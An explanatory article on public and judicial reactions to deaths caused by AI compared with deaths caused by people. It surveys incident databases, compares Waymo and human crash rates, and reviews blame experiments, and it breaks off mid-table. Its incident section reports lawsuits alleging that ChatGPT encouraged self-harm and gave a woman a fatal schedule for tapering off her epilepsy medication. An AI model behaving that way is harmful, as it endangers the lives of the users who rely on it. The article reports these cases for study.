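# How people judge deaths caused by AI systems compared with deaths caused by people

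## What does it mean to compare a death caused by AI with one caused by a person?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive cars, answer medical questions, help armies choose targets and keep lonely people company, and some of these uses have ended in deaths. Psychologists, legal scholars and traffic researchers study how the public reacts to such deaths, especially whether people react more harshly than if a person had done the same thing. Their research covers moral judgment, news coverage and how much safety people demand before they let a machine take over a job from humans. Much of it concerns cars, which are involved in many of the recorded cases.

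### Deaths on record

Most of what is known about the range of these deaths comes from a few public databases of news stories and readers' submissions. For *Death by AI*, a survey for a technology-ethics conference in November 2025, Tuovinen searched three of them for fatal and near-fatal incidents. The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from AI, and the AIAAIC Repository is similar but also accepts incidents that don't involve AI. Tuovinen searched both for words such as "fatal", "kill" and "suicide". The third database is a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses software to classify news articles. Tuovinen searched it for incidents with the severity label "death", then sorted the results from all three databases into five categories.

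Robots were by far the largest category, with more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 of these were fatal crashes of cars with some degree of automation, mostly Teslas, and about 15 involved weapons or other military systems. "Essential services" covers systems meant to protect or care for people, such as a gunfire detector connected with a police raid in which a teenager died, or a system for ranking liver transplant patients. "Hazardous guidance" is advice that can kill whoever follows it, and the clearest cases are people who died following a navigation app's directions. "Algorithmic recommendations" are mostly social media feeds, with reports of suicides and fatal accidents among people allegedly influenced by TikTok or Instagram content. The last category, "conversational agents", covers companion chatbots. Tuovinen found two cases in which people suspected that a chatbot had driven someone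 to suicide.

That last figure is out of date. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, from December 2026, describes lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and, in some cases, suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit over hazardous guidance, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive. An OECD monitor entry from May 2026 links more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran to a reported error in AI-enabled target recognition.

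"Linked to AI" is a much weaker claim than "caused by AI". Tuovinen warns that the role of AI is unclear in many entries. In many of the Tesla crashes, nobody has established whether Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was on. Industrial robots usually run on conventional programming, surgeons control surgical robots remotely, and in almost all the military cases a human operator decided to engage. Tuovinen also sorted the entries alone and calls the findings tentative.

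The databases define AI incidents loosely. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database covers any alleged harm or near harm in which "an AI system is implicated", and the OECD's monitor includes events in which AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Police in Dallas said that a car struck a man and sent him into a Waymo robotaxi, a self-driving car that carries paying passengers, in the opposite lane, CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death could easily be classified as an AI death, although by the police's account another car hit him first.

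The counts also don't show how often AI causes deaths. The AI Incident Database held about 1,000 incidents when Tuovinen searched it, and by mid-November 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1828. But Atherton (2026) cautions in *AI Incident Roundup*, on the database's blog, that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors happened to research that season. The database also probably misses many incidents because it depends on public media reports, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

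### Judgment, attention and tolerance

Someone who complains of a double standard for machines may be comparing blame, attention or tolerance. The complaint may be that, when the facts of a pedestrian's death are settled, people blame a program that was driving more than they would blame a person. It may be about how many articles or minutes of television each death receives. Or it may be about the rate of deaths (per 100 million miles of driving, say) that people will accept before they want a driver off the road.

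*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) cites evidence that people react differently to machines' mistakes than to people's, points to the wide coverage of a few crashes, and mentions research in which people wanted automated cars to be many times safer than human drivers. These three things are easy to mistake for a single attitude.

How much people blame an AI system for a death can differ from how much news coverage the death gets, how safe they want the system to be, and whether they support the technology. Plane crashes get far more coverage per death than car crashes, but few people conclude that pilots are more blameworthy than motorists. A father might want self-driving cars to be ten times safer than human drivers before they share a street with his children, yet blame the car for a particular crash no more than he would blame a neighbour.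 Someone else might be furious with a machine over one death but support the technology because they believe it kills less often overall (crash statistics can test that belief). So an experiment on blame cannot show that newspapers treat robotaxis unfairly, and a lopsided count of headlines is not evidence that readers judge unfairly.

A double standard, in the strict sense, means judging two agents differently when every relevant fact about their conduct is the same. This definition fits single events best. In news coverage, the equivalent would be giving extra attention to deaths caused by AI that are no more novel or informative than the deaths journalists ignore. In decisions about how many deaths to tolerate, it would be holding a machine to a lower death rate than a person when both bring the same benefits and put the same people at risk.

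Much of the dispute is over what counts as "relevant". If a whole fleet of cars is liable to repeat one car's mistake, while a person's mistake does not carry over to other drivers, then people who react more harshly to the car may be responding to a real difference rather than applying a double standard.

### Changing only the agent

A fair comparison keeps the action, circumstances and outcome the same and changes only whether the agent is a person or an AI. Real accidents almost never come in such pairs, which is why much of the evidence comes from invented stories. Even in an invented story, it is hard to change the agent without changing anything else.

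Two groups can read the same description and picture different situations if one is told that a person was driving and the other that a machine was. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a drunk person jumping in front of a car, which may be hard for human reflexes but easy for a computer. Their other example is a stationary vehicle that a driver can pass only by illegally crossing the centre line, which may be easy for a person but hard for a computer. When they asked participants to rate driving situations, identical ones were rated as more difficult and more novel if a machine was driving.

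A machine's failure can also be the fault of the company that made it. When a tired driver looks away for two seconds, most of the failure lies in those two seconds, but a self-driving car's failure may go back to a design choice made years earlier or a manager's decision that the software was ready. A participant who gives the car 80 points of blame out of 100 may really be thinking of the manager. Franklin and colleagues observe that a machine should, if anything, share blame with more parties than a human driver does, such as developers, designers and manufacturers. Whether it does in a given study depends partly on whether the questionnaire lists the company as a separate answer.

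Thousands of self-driving cars may run the same software, so one car's mistake is stronger evidence about the others than one person's misreading of a road sign is about the next driver. The AI Incident Database calls a recurring failure an "incident variant", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains as an event that resembles an earlier incident in its causes, its harms and the system involved. Atherton lists a case from April 2026 in which Waymo robotaxis reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. Even if an experimenter describes only one car on one street, readers may still think of the whole fleet.

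### What researchers ask

Studies in this field use several measures, and the results do not carry over from one to another automatically. The questions below are illustrations.

| Measure | Meaning | A question that would capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | The agent deserves moral criticism for the harm | How much blame does the driver deserve? |
| Causal responsibility | How far the agent's action brought about the harm | To what extent did the driver cause the crash? |
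| Wrongness | The action broke a moral rule | How morally wrong was the driver's decision? |
| Damages | Money that a court orders someone to pay for the harm | How much should the manufacturer pay the family? |
| Trust | Willingness to rely on the agent | Would you let this car drive you home? |
| Acceptability | Whether an action or a level of risk is tolerable | Should cars with this safety record be on public roads? |

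Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, argues that blame and wrongness are different judgments. People normally call an action morally wrong when someone did it on purpose. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" in American English, Malle found one that arguably referred to unintentional behaviour. People also assign blame for accidents. They consider whether the agent caused the harm and whether it was intentional, and if it wasn't, whether the agent could have prevented it and had a duty to. Most deaths in car crashes are unintentional, so it is usually better to ask about blame than about wrongness. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, likewise hold that judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment depend to different degrees on what the agent was thinking and on the outcome.

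The moral term used in a question can change the results considerably. Malle describes an experiment on a dilemma in which diverting a train saves many people but kills one. In one group, 65% said diverting it was permissible. In a second group, 49% called it wrong, though only about 35% should have if "wrong" meant "not permissible". "Acceptable" needs similar care because moral psychologists usually apply it to an act, while people debating safety often apply it to a death rate.

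The word "responsibility" is even more ambiguous. It can mean having caused something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions, or deserving blame, and Malle reports that moral psychologists have almost entirely abandoned it as a measure. This ambiguity is a serious problem with machines, which may cause harm without deserving any blame. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* summarises the philosopher John Danaher's view that a robot can cause an injury without being an appropriate target for retributive blame, because it has no beliefs, intentions or sensitivity to moral reasons.

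The public draws this line less sharply. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States to rate AI systems, animals, objects and people. Two of the questions were how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. A Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving feature had the highest average score on these two questions among 14 AI systems, about level with a chimpanzee and below a corporation.

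It is unclear what people mean when they rate how much an AI system is to blame for a death. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, distinguishes functional badness (the thing is faulty) from moral badness (it violated a moral norm), and adds that one person can see an error as a defect while another sees the same error as a moral wrong. A participant who gives a car a high blame score may mean little more than that the car is faulty.

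### Self-driving and partly automated cars

The level of automation in the car a study describes matters just as much. SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the car controls either its steering or its speed. At Level 2, it controls both, but a person must watch the road constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but the person has to take over on request. A Level 4 car does all the driving within a defined area or set of conditions, without needing anyone to step in. Level 5 removes those limits.

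A partly automated car here means a Level 2 car, which steers and brakes while a person watches and takes over when needed. A self-driving car does all the driving in the area where it operates, which in practice means Level 4. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* quotes Waymo's report to the US road-safety regulator on a collision in Miami Beach in July 2026. A human-driven car hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a robotaxi that was standing still with its Level 4 system engaged.

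Product names blur the distinction between human and AI control. Tesla's Full Self-Driving still required an attentive driver when Tuovinen compiled the survey, so the Tesla crashes that dominate the survey's vehicle cases are mostly evidence about a person and a machine together. In such crashes, people can also blame the driver. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that people shift responsibility towards the vehicle or its maker when the driver cannot override the car.

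### How a vignette experiment works

In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly give people versions of a short story that differ in one detail, then ask for a judgment. In their first study, Franklin and colleagues varied two details at once: the driver (human or machine) and the driving situations (simple or complex). They randomly divided 198 participants into four groups, one for each combination. Everyone read six stories in which the driver made a mistake and crashed, and scored the driver separately for blame and for causing the crash.

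Random assignment spreads participants who distrust technology or have been in a crash across the groups, so a difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the wording. Each participant also read about only one kind of driver. Someone who reads both versions can see what the researchers are testing and may give equal scores to look fair. The machine drivers received somewhat more blame.

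Researchers answer with an effect size, written d: the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the answers. Suppose that people who read about a machine give an average blame score of 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and people who read about a human give 4.6. Suppose also that the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers typically lie from their group's average, is 1.5 in both groups. Then

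d = (5.2 − 4.6) / 1.5 = 0.4

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve and we draw one person from each group at random, the person who read about the machine gives the higher score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were alike. Many people who read about a human driver are therefore harsher than many who read about a machine.

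In their second study, Franklin and colleagues asked participants how much they had expected a mistake, which is a different question from blame. The average was 5.35 for machine drivers (standard deviation 1.25) and 5.02 for human drivers (standard deviation 1.45). Squaring the two standard deviations, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives a combined standard deviation of about 1.35, so d is 0.33 / 1.35, or 0.24.

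Dividing the gap by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a 100-point scale. But d also depends on how much participants disagree with one another. In a like-minded group with a standard deviation of 1.0, the same gap of 0.6 points would give d = 0.6. Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. With 100 people in each group, an observed d of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7.

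## How do the real death and injury rates compare?

Whether people overreact to deaths caused by AI depends partly on how common those deaths are. The best data are on road crashes, because police record them and government agencies estimate how far people drive. But Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

### Human drivers

About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first half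 of the year, but the council counts deaths more broadly, including those up to 100 days after a crash and those from crashes on private ground such as driveways.

These averages cover driving on freeways and side streets, by both sober and drunk drivers. According to the council, 30% of traffic deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver. Robotaxis have mostly driven on city streets, so researchers usually compare them with people driving in the same cities.

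### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 82% fewer that injured anyone and 82% fewer that set off an airbag. In an earlier update, covering just over 220 million miles, Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 94%.

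Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, or 95% fewer. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo employees also built the human benchmark, using a method that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe in a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles. They took police-reported crashes and official mileage data from the areas where Waymo operates, and kept only the types of vehicle and road that match its service. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense parts of a city tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for crashes with any injury, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of them are never reported to the police. It does not adjust the figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

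Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate for crashes with any injury would fall from 3.77 per million miles to about 2.6, which is still almost four times Waymo's 0.67. Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to hurt, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

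The comparison still has some gaps. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data don't show when people drive, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious category if it can't get the police report. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but the mileage is Waymo's own count.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is better suited to showing what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic than whether a robotaxi drives as well as an alert, sober person. There are no good figures on how many miles alert, sober people drive. But if drunk drivers accounted for 30% of the serious crashes in the benchmark, removing those crashes would still leave about 41, compared with Waymo's 3.

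### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents without the automation engaged and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736 reports.

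Many of these crashes were trivial. For most of this period companies had to report any physical contact, while people generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes perhaps $1,000 of damage, and often don't report it even then. So the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes.

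Of the crashes that passed, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. The human benchmark is the number of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, divided by federal mileage estimates.

| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 |
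| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The Waymo figure for Austin, an apparent exception, comes from two crashes in about 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

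The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used human drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars work. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the two human rates for injury crashes almost match in Phoenix (about 1.3 per million miles) and Los Angeles (about 1.7), but in San Francisco Waymo's is 4.6 and IIHS's is 1.3. IIHS probably understates Waymo's advantage there, unless Waymo's weighting exaggerates how dangerous those districts are.

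The IIHS method has weaknesses of its own. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the researchers had to rely on Waymo for its mileage data. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes the car was empty, which lowers the injury rate. The researchers also point out that having fewer crashes than human drivers doesn't by itself make a robotaxi "safe", because the human average includes people who drive badly.

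### Too few miles to compare deaths

Neither set of figures settles whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because deaths are so rare. At the national rate for 2025, we would expect about three deaths over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026:

271.3 million miles × 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles ≈ 3.0 deaths

Suppose that there had been no deaths at all. If we expect λ deaths on average and they happen independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). For λ = 3, that is about 5%. So a record of zero deaths would rule out, with 95% confidence, any true rate above

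3 deaths / 271.3 million miles ≈ 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles

That limit is the same as the national rate, so even a record with no deaths would only just be enough to suggest that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than average. At 220 million miles, the limit would have been about 1.4, so a record with no deaths would not have been enough. But it wouldn't have shown that the cars were as deadly as human drivers either, because a true rate of 0.1 would have fitted it even better.

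Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) cites an estimate by Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. At the 4 million miles a week it reported in June 2026, Waymo would need more than eight more years to reach that total, though it could get there sooner because it keeps expanding.

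Until then, injuries are the best guide. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper by a writer whose wife works at Google, Waymo's sister company, argues that cars that hit fewer pedestrians and set off fewer airbags will very probably kill fewer people too. That seems likely, especially since drink-driving and speeding play a part in many deaths. But a machine could crash less often than people do and still have deadlier crashes. For example, Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, suspects that robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often. In the IIHS data, at least one person was unbelted in 5 of the 33 Waymo crashes with people on board.

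### Involved or at fault

By September 2025, after 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another vehicle. Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, reported that this was the first fatal collision in the US involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In the other crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the motorcyclist.

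Zipper quotes Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who argues that Waymo has a worse death rate than average. Its cars were involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one every 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death.

However, these figures count different things. Suppose two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person. That is one death in 200,000 miles of driving, but each car has been in a fatal crash after only 100,000 miles. The Argument uses this example to show that Waymo looks worse when its rate of involvement in fatal crashes is compared with human deaths per mile. Koopman prefers to split each death among the vehicles in the crash, so a death in a crash between a Waymo and two other vehicles adds a third of a death to Waymo's total.

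| How to count | Waymo, to September 2025 | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Every fatal crash the car was involved in | One per 64 million miles | One per 56 million miles |
| Each death split among the vehicles | 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles | One per 80 million miles |
| Only deaths the driver caused | None | Needs a rate for at-fault drivers only |

The last row makes Waymo look best, but applying that rule only to robotaxis would be unfair, because many human drivers have also been hit while stopped at a red light.

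The IIHS data allow a closer comparison of involvement in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect Waymo's vehicles to have been in about 6 fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles. The 3 or so serious crashes that Waymo had recorded by June 2026 should include the fatal ones, so probably 2 or 3 were fatal. That is encouraging, but if the true average were 6, chance alone would produce 3 or fewer about 15% of the time.

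With so few cases, one crash can change the result. Researchers at Hunter College and the group Open Plans found, in a report covered by Gothamist, that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. But Miller (2026) points out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that a San Francisco crash in which the Waymo was standing still accounts for a third of Waymo's rate. Without it, the ratio would be about 1. The researchers also cite discrepancies in the city's data on human drivers.

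The death in Dallas, where another car knocked a man into a Waymo, happened too late to be included in any of these figures. It will count as a fatal crash involving a Waymo, although *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour and that police said nobody was at fault.

### Other companies' cars

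Waymo's record is evidence only about Waymo's own cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other robotaxi companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In the IIHS data, Waymo had 89 crashes serious enough to report to the police and Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, had 50, but we can't tell which was safer without Cruise's mileage.

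Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to Electrek. Human drivers in the IIHS study would have had one or two reportable crashes in that many miles, so the distance is far too short to tell a good system from a bad one.

Most of the Tesla deaths in the incident databases involve partly automated cars. IIHS notes that these carry different risks, because supervising the system is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore no evidence that partly automated cars are safe, and a death in one is little evidence that Waymo's driverless cars are dangerous.

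Waymo's past safety record may not apply to its future cars. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, since a bad update could suddenly make a safe car dangerous. Waymo says it tests every major update rigorously. Its data so far also come from five areas with little snow, and its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

### What crash rates leave out

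A robotaxi can endanger people without hitting anything. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that a Waymo blocked an ambulance at a mass shooting in Austin. If a patient died because an ambulance arrived late, crash statistics would probably not include the death. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and jammed major intersections. According to The Robot Report, Austin's school district listed 19 times a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus.

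Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes that involve no contact with its car, such as when another driver swerves to avoid it and hits a tree. Police data leave out human-driven cars in the same position, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but neither rate includes the harm from these crashes.

Robotaxis could also increase the amount of driving. Koopman prefers to measure deaths per person rather than per mile, because a safer car can still lead to more deaths if people use it enough. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so they would need to drive more than five times as many miles as they replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose. But someone who takes a robotaxi instead of a bus or train may be giving up a safer way to travel.

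### Chatbots have no usable base rate

The lawsuits over ChatGPT are a list of alleged cases, and there is no obvious number to divide them by to get a rate. Crashes can be divided by miles driven because every mile is another chance to crash. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be users, hours, messages, or only conversations with people who are already thinking about suicide. Each choice would give a very different rate.

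It would also be hard to know which deaths to count. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot every week, and each year 10 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide for reasons that have nothing to do with it. That is 10,000 deaths a year among its users, and many of those people will have talked to the chatbot shortly before they died. If the chatbot also raised the risk by 1%, it would cause 100 more deaths a year, whereas if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent 100, with no record of who had been saved. Either way, some families would find disturbing conversations on a relative's phone, and some would sue. A court might establish that a chatbot gave one person terrible advice, but that wouldn't tell us whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

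Comparing chatbots with people is no easier. A robotaxi does the same job as a human driver on the same street, but a chatbot might replace a therapist, a friend, a web search or nothing. People who turn to one in distress may also have already been at higher risk of suicide. Researchers would need to follow similar people with and without access to a chatbot, and the groups would have to be very large because suicide is rare.

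## Do people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same crash?

Most experiments that change only who was driving find that people blame a self-driving car slightly more than a human driver, with effect sizes mostly between 0.15 and 0.4. Sometimes there is no difference, and in certain situations people blame the human driver more. Most of the invented crashes injure people or damage cars without killing anyone, so there is less evidence about deaths.

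### Mistakes in easy and hard situations

In their first study, with 198 people, Franklin and colleagues found that participants blamed machine drivers slightly more than human drivers. They then ran a larger study with 317 people. Each participant read five stories in which either a person or a machine made a mistake and crashed, and scored the driver's blame on a 100-point scale. Some groups read about simple situations, some about complex ones with more to keep track of, and some about novel ones that a driver would rarely have met before.

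Participants blamed the machine more than the human in both novel and complex situations. In simple situations, the difference was too small to be sure of. We might have expected people to go easier on the machine in novel situations, because computers often cope badly with the unfamiliar, and to be harder on it in complex ones, because computers react quickly.

Franklin and colleagues don't give an effect size for blame, but we can estimate one. For two groups of similar size,

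d ≈ 2 × √(F / N)

where N is the number of participants and F is the statistic that researchers use to test whether the groups' averages differ. In the second study F was 7.81 for the type of driver, so d ≈ 2 × √(7.81 / 317), or 0.31. The first study gives 0.34. On the 100-point scale, a d of 0.31 is a gap of roughly 5 points.

The situation affected blame much more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. On average, participants gave 73 points of blame for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

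### Adding the facts of the crash

Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to imagine investigating a crash at a busy intersection. Either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving car had collided with another car and injured that car's driver. The researchers deliberately left the cause unclear at first. Participants rated how much they blamed the taxi driver or the self-driving car, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

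The self-driving car averaged 64.0 and the taxi driver 59.8, a small difference (d = 0.16). With so many participants, it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if we drew one person from each group at random, the one judging the self-driving car would be harsher only about 55% of the time.

Participants then learned five facts, one at a time: whether the driver or car had wanted the crash, had caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, could have prevented it, and had tried to prevent it. The researchers set each fact to yes or no at random. After all five, average blame had risen to 72.9 and the gap between driver and car had disappeared. Given the sample size, any remaining difference was probably no more than about 3 points.

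The experiment can't quite show that people blame machines more only when they have to guess what happened, because everyone received the facts. No group rated the same crash twice without learning anything new, so repeated questioning alone may have narrowed the gap. Many of the combinations were also strange. For example, half of the people judging a self-driving car learned that it had hit the other car on purpose.

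### Fatal crashes

Peng Liu and Yong Du ran some of the few experiments that involve a death. In one, 325 people in China read a news report about a partly automated car that killed a pedestrian. The human driver caused the crash in one version of the report, and the automated driving system caused it in the other. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later re-analysed the data in *Road Rage Against the Machine*. On a ten-point scale, participants' average blame rating was 7.92 for the automated system and its manufacturer and 7.42 for the human driver (d = 0.27). The gap in ratings of causal responsibility was slightly larger (d = 0.36).

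Each participant in this experiment read about only one culprit, either the driver or the car. A press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, makes it sound as though participants compared the two.

Two features of Liu and Du's work may have widened the gap. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that Liu and Du attributed the automated system's crash to a "malfunction" and the human driver's to "inattentiveness", so the stories differed in more than who or what caused the crash. Participants also scored the system jointly with its manufacturer, so anger at a car company could raise the system's score but not the human driver's.

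*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which Liu, Du and Xu found a similar pattern. People rated a crash as more serious and less acceptable if a self-driving car had caused it than if a human driver had, even when the victim died in both versions. They also held the automated system more responsible, including for crashes that somebody else had caused. That last result is hard to explain by a belief that the machine drove badly.

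Psychologists in Düsseldorf showed 360 people sketches of a vehicle that could no longer brake or swerve to avoid a death. It could either hit an obstacle and kill the person inside, or carry on and kill one, two or five pedestrians. Participants rated the human driver's or self-driving car's action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). According to *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), they approved more of actions that saved more lives, whoever was driving, but they always found the human driver's action more justifiable than the same action by the self-driving car.

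These participants judged a choice between two terrible options, whereas most real crashes involve carelessness or a system that failed to notice something. The Düsseldorf result is evidence that people are generally reluctant to approve of what machines do, but it is only weak evidence about blame for ordinary crashes.

### The stopped bus

To cover a wider range of accidents, Zhang and colleagues at Cardiff University gave 206 people in the UK six stories, each with three endings: a near miss, a minor accident that only damaged property, and a major accident that also injured someone. Participants imagined riding as a passenger. Half read that an advanced computer system was driving and half that an experienced person was, both with "an impeccable safety record".

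In five of the stories, participants blamed the computer more, with an effect size of about 0.4 by the same estimate as before. Most of these stories involved sudden emergencies, such as a child running out from between parked cars or a deer jumping onto the road. In the sixth story, pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus as the car was passing it. Participants blamed the human driver more in this story, by almost as much.

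*The Blame Game*, a conference paper by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the average difference across all six stories was small enough that it could have been due to chance (p = .075). So the overall result depends heavily on which accidents the researchers wrote about. With three stories like the bus and three like the deer, they might have found no overall difference.

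Participants blamed the computer more than a human driver after an accident but not after a near miss, although the car had done much the same thing in both.

In a second experiment, with 200 people, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the result from the bus story was a fluke. They suspected that people expect computers to react faster but humans to be better at seeing trouble coming, and that passengers getting off a bus are a warning that a human driver should notice. So they wrote four pairs of stories, with a warning in one story of each pair and none in the other. In one pair, a pedestrian on the kerb either faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out, or faced away and stepped out backwards. In another, pedestrians appeared from in front of either a bus or a lorry.

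As predicted, participants tended to blame the computer more when there was no warning and the human driver more when there was. The evidence for this pattern was not strong (p = .032), so the finding needs repeating, but it suggests that the bus result did not depend only on the details of one story. Even after the crashes with a warning, participants trusted the computer less than the human driver to drive safely in future, so they could blame a human driver more and still prefer to ride with one.

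### What 967 judges decided

Most of these participants were members of the public who took part online. Rachlinski, a law professor at Cornell, and Wistrich, a retired federal magistrate judge, instead tested 967 judges, who decide such cases for a living. They recruited the judges at training conferences, and almost all were trial judges in the United States (33 were Canadian). They are confident that more than 90% of the judges in the room took part, so the results don't just reflect the views of judges interested in technology.

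In the first experiment, which was about fault, 531 judges in Minnesota, Texas and Ohio imagined presiding over a case against a taxi company. A woman was jaywalking and glanced at her phone to check that her daughter had got home from school. A taxi hit her without braking because a flash of light from a mirrored building had fooled either the human driver's eyes or the self-driving car's sensors. She had a badly sprained ankle, cuts and bruises. The judges also read that the two kinds of taxi have similar accident rates.

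They then divided responsibility for the accident between the woman and the taxi company, in percentages that had to add up to 100. On average, they assigned the company 52% when the taxi was driving itself and 43% when a person was driving. The difference, a d of about 0.37, is close to what researchers find with the public.

The consequences for the injured woman could be much larger than those averages suggest, because in all three states a pedestrian who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing. When the taxi was driving itself, 67% of judges assigned the company at least half of the fault, compared with 51% when a person was driving. So for about one judge in six, whether she received any money would have depended on the type of driver.

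In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers also gave the human driver a name.

| Driver | Average fault assigned to the taxi company | Judges who assigned it at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 43% | 49% |
| Brad | 39% | 43% |

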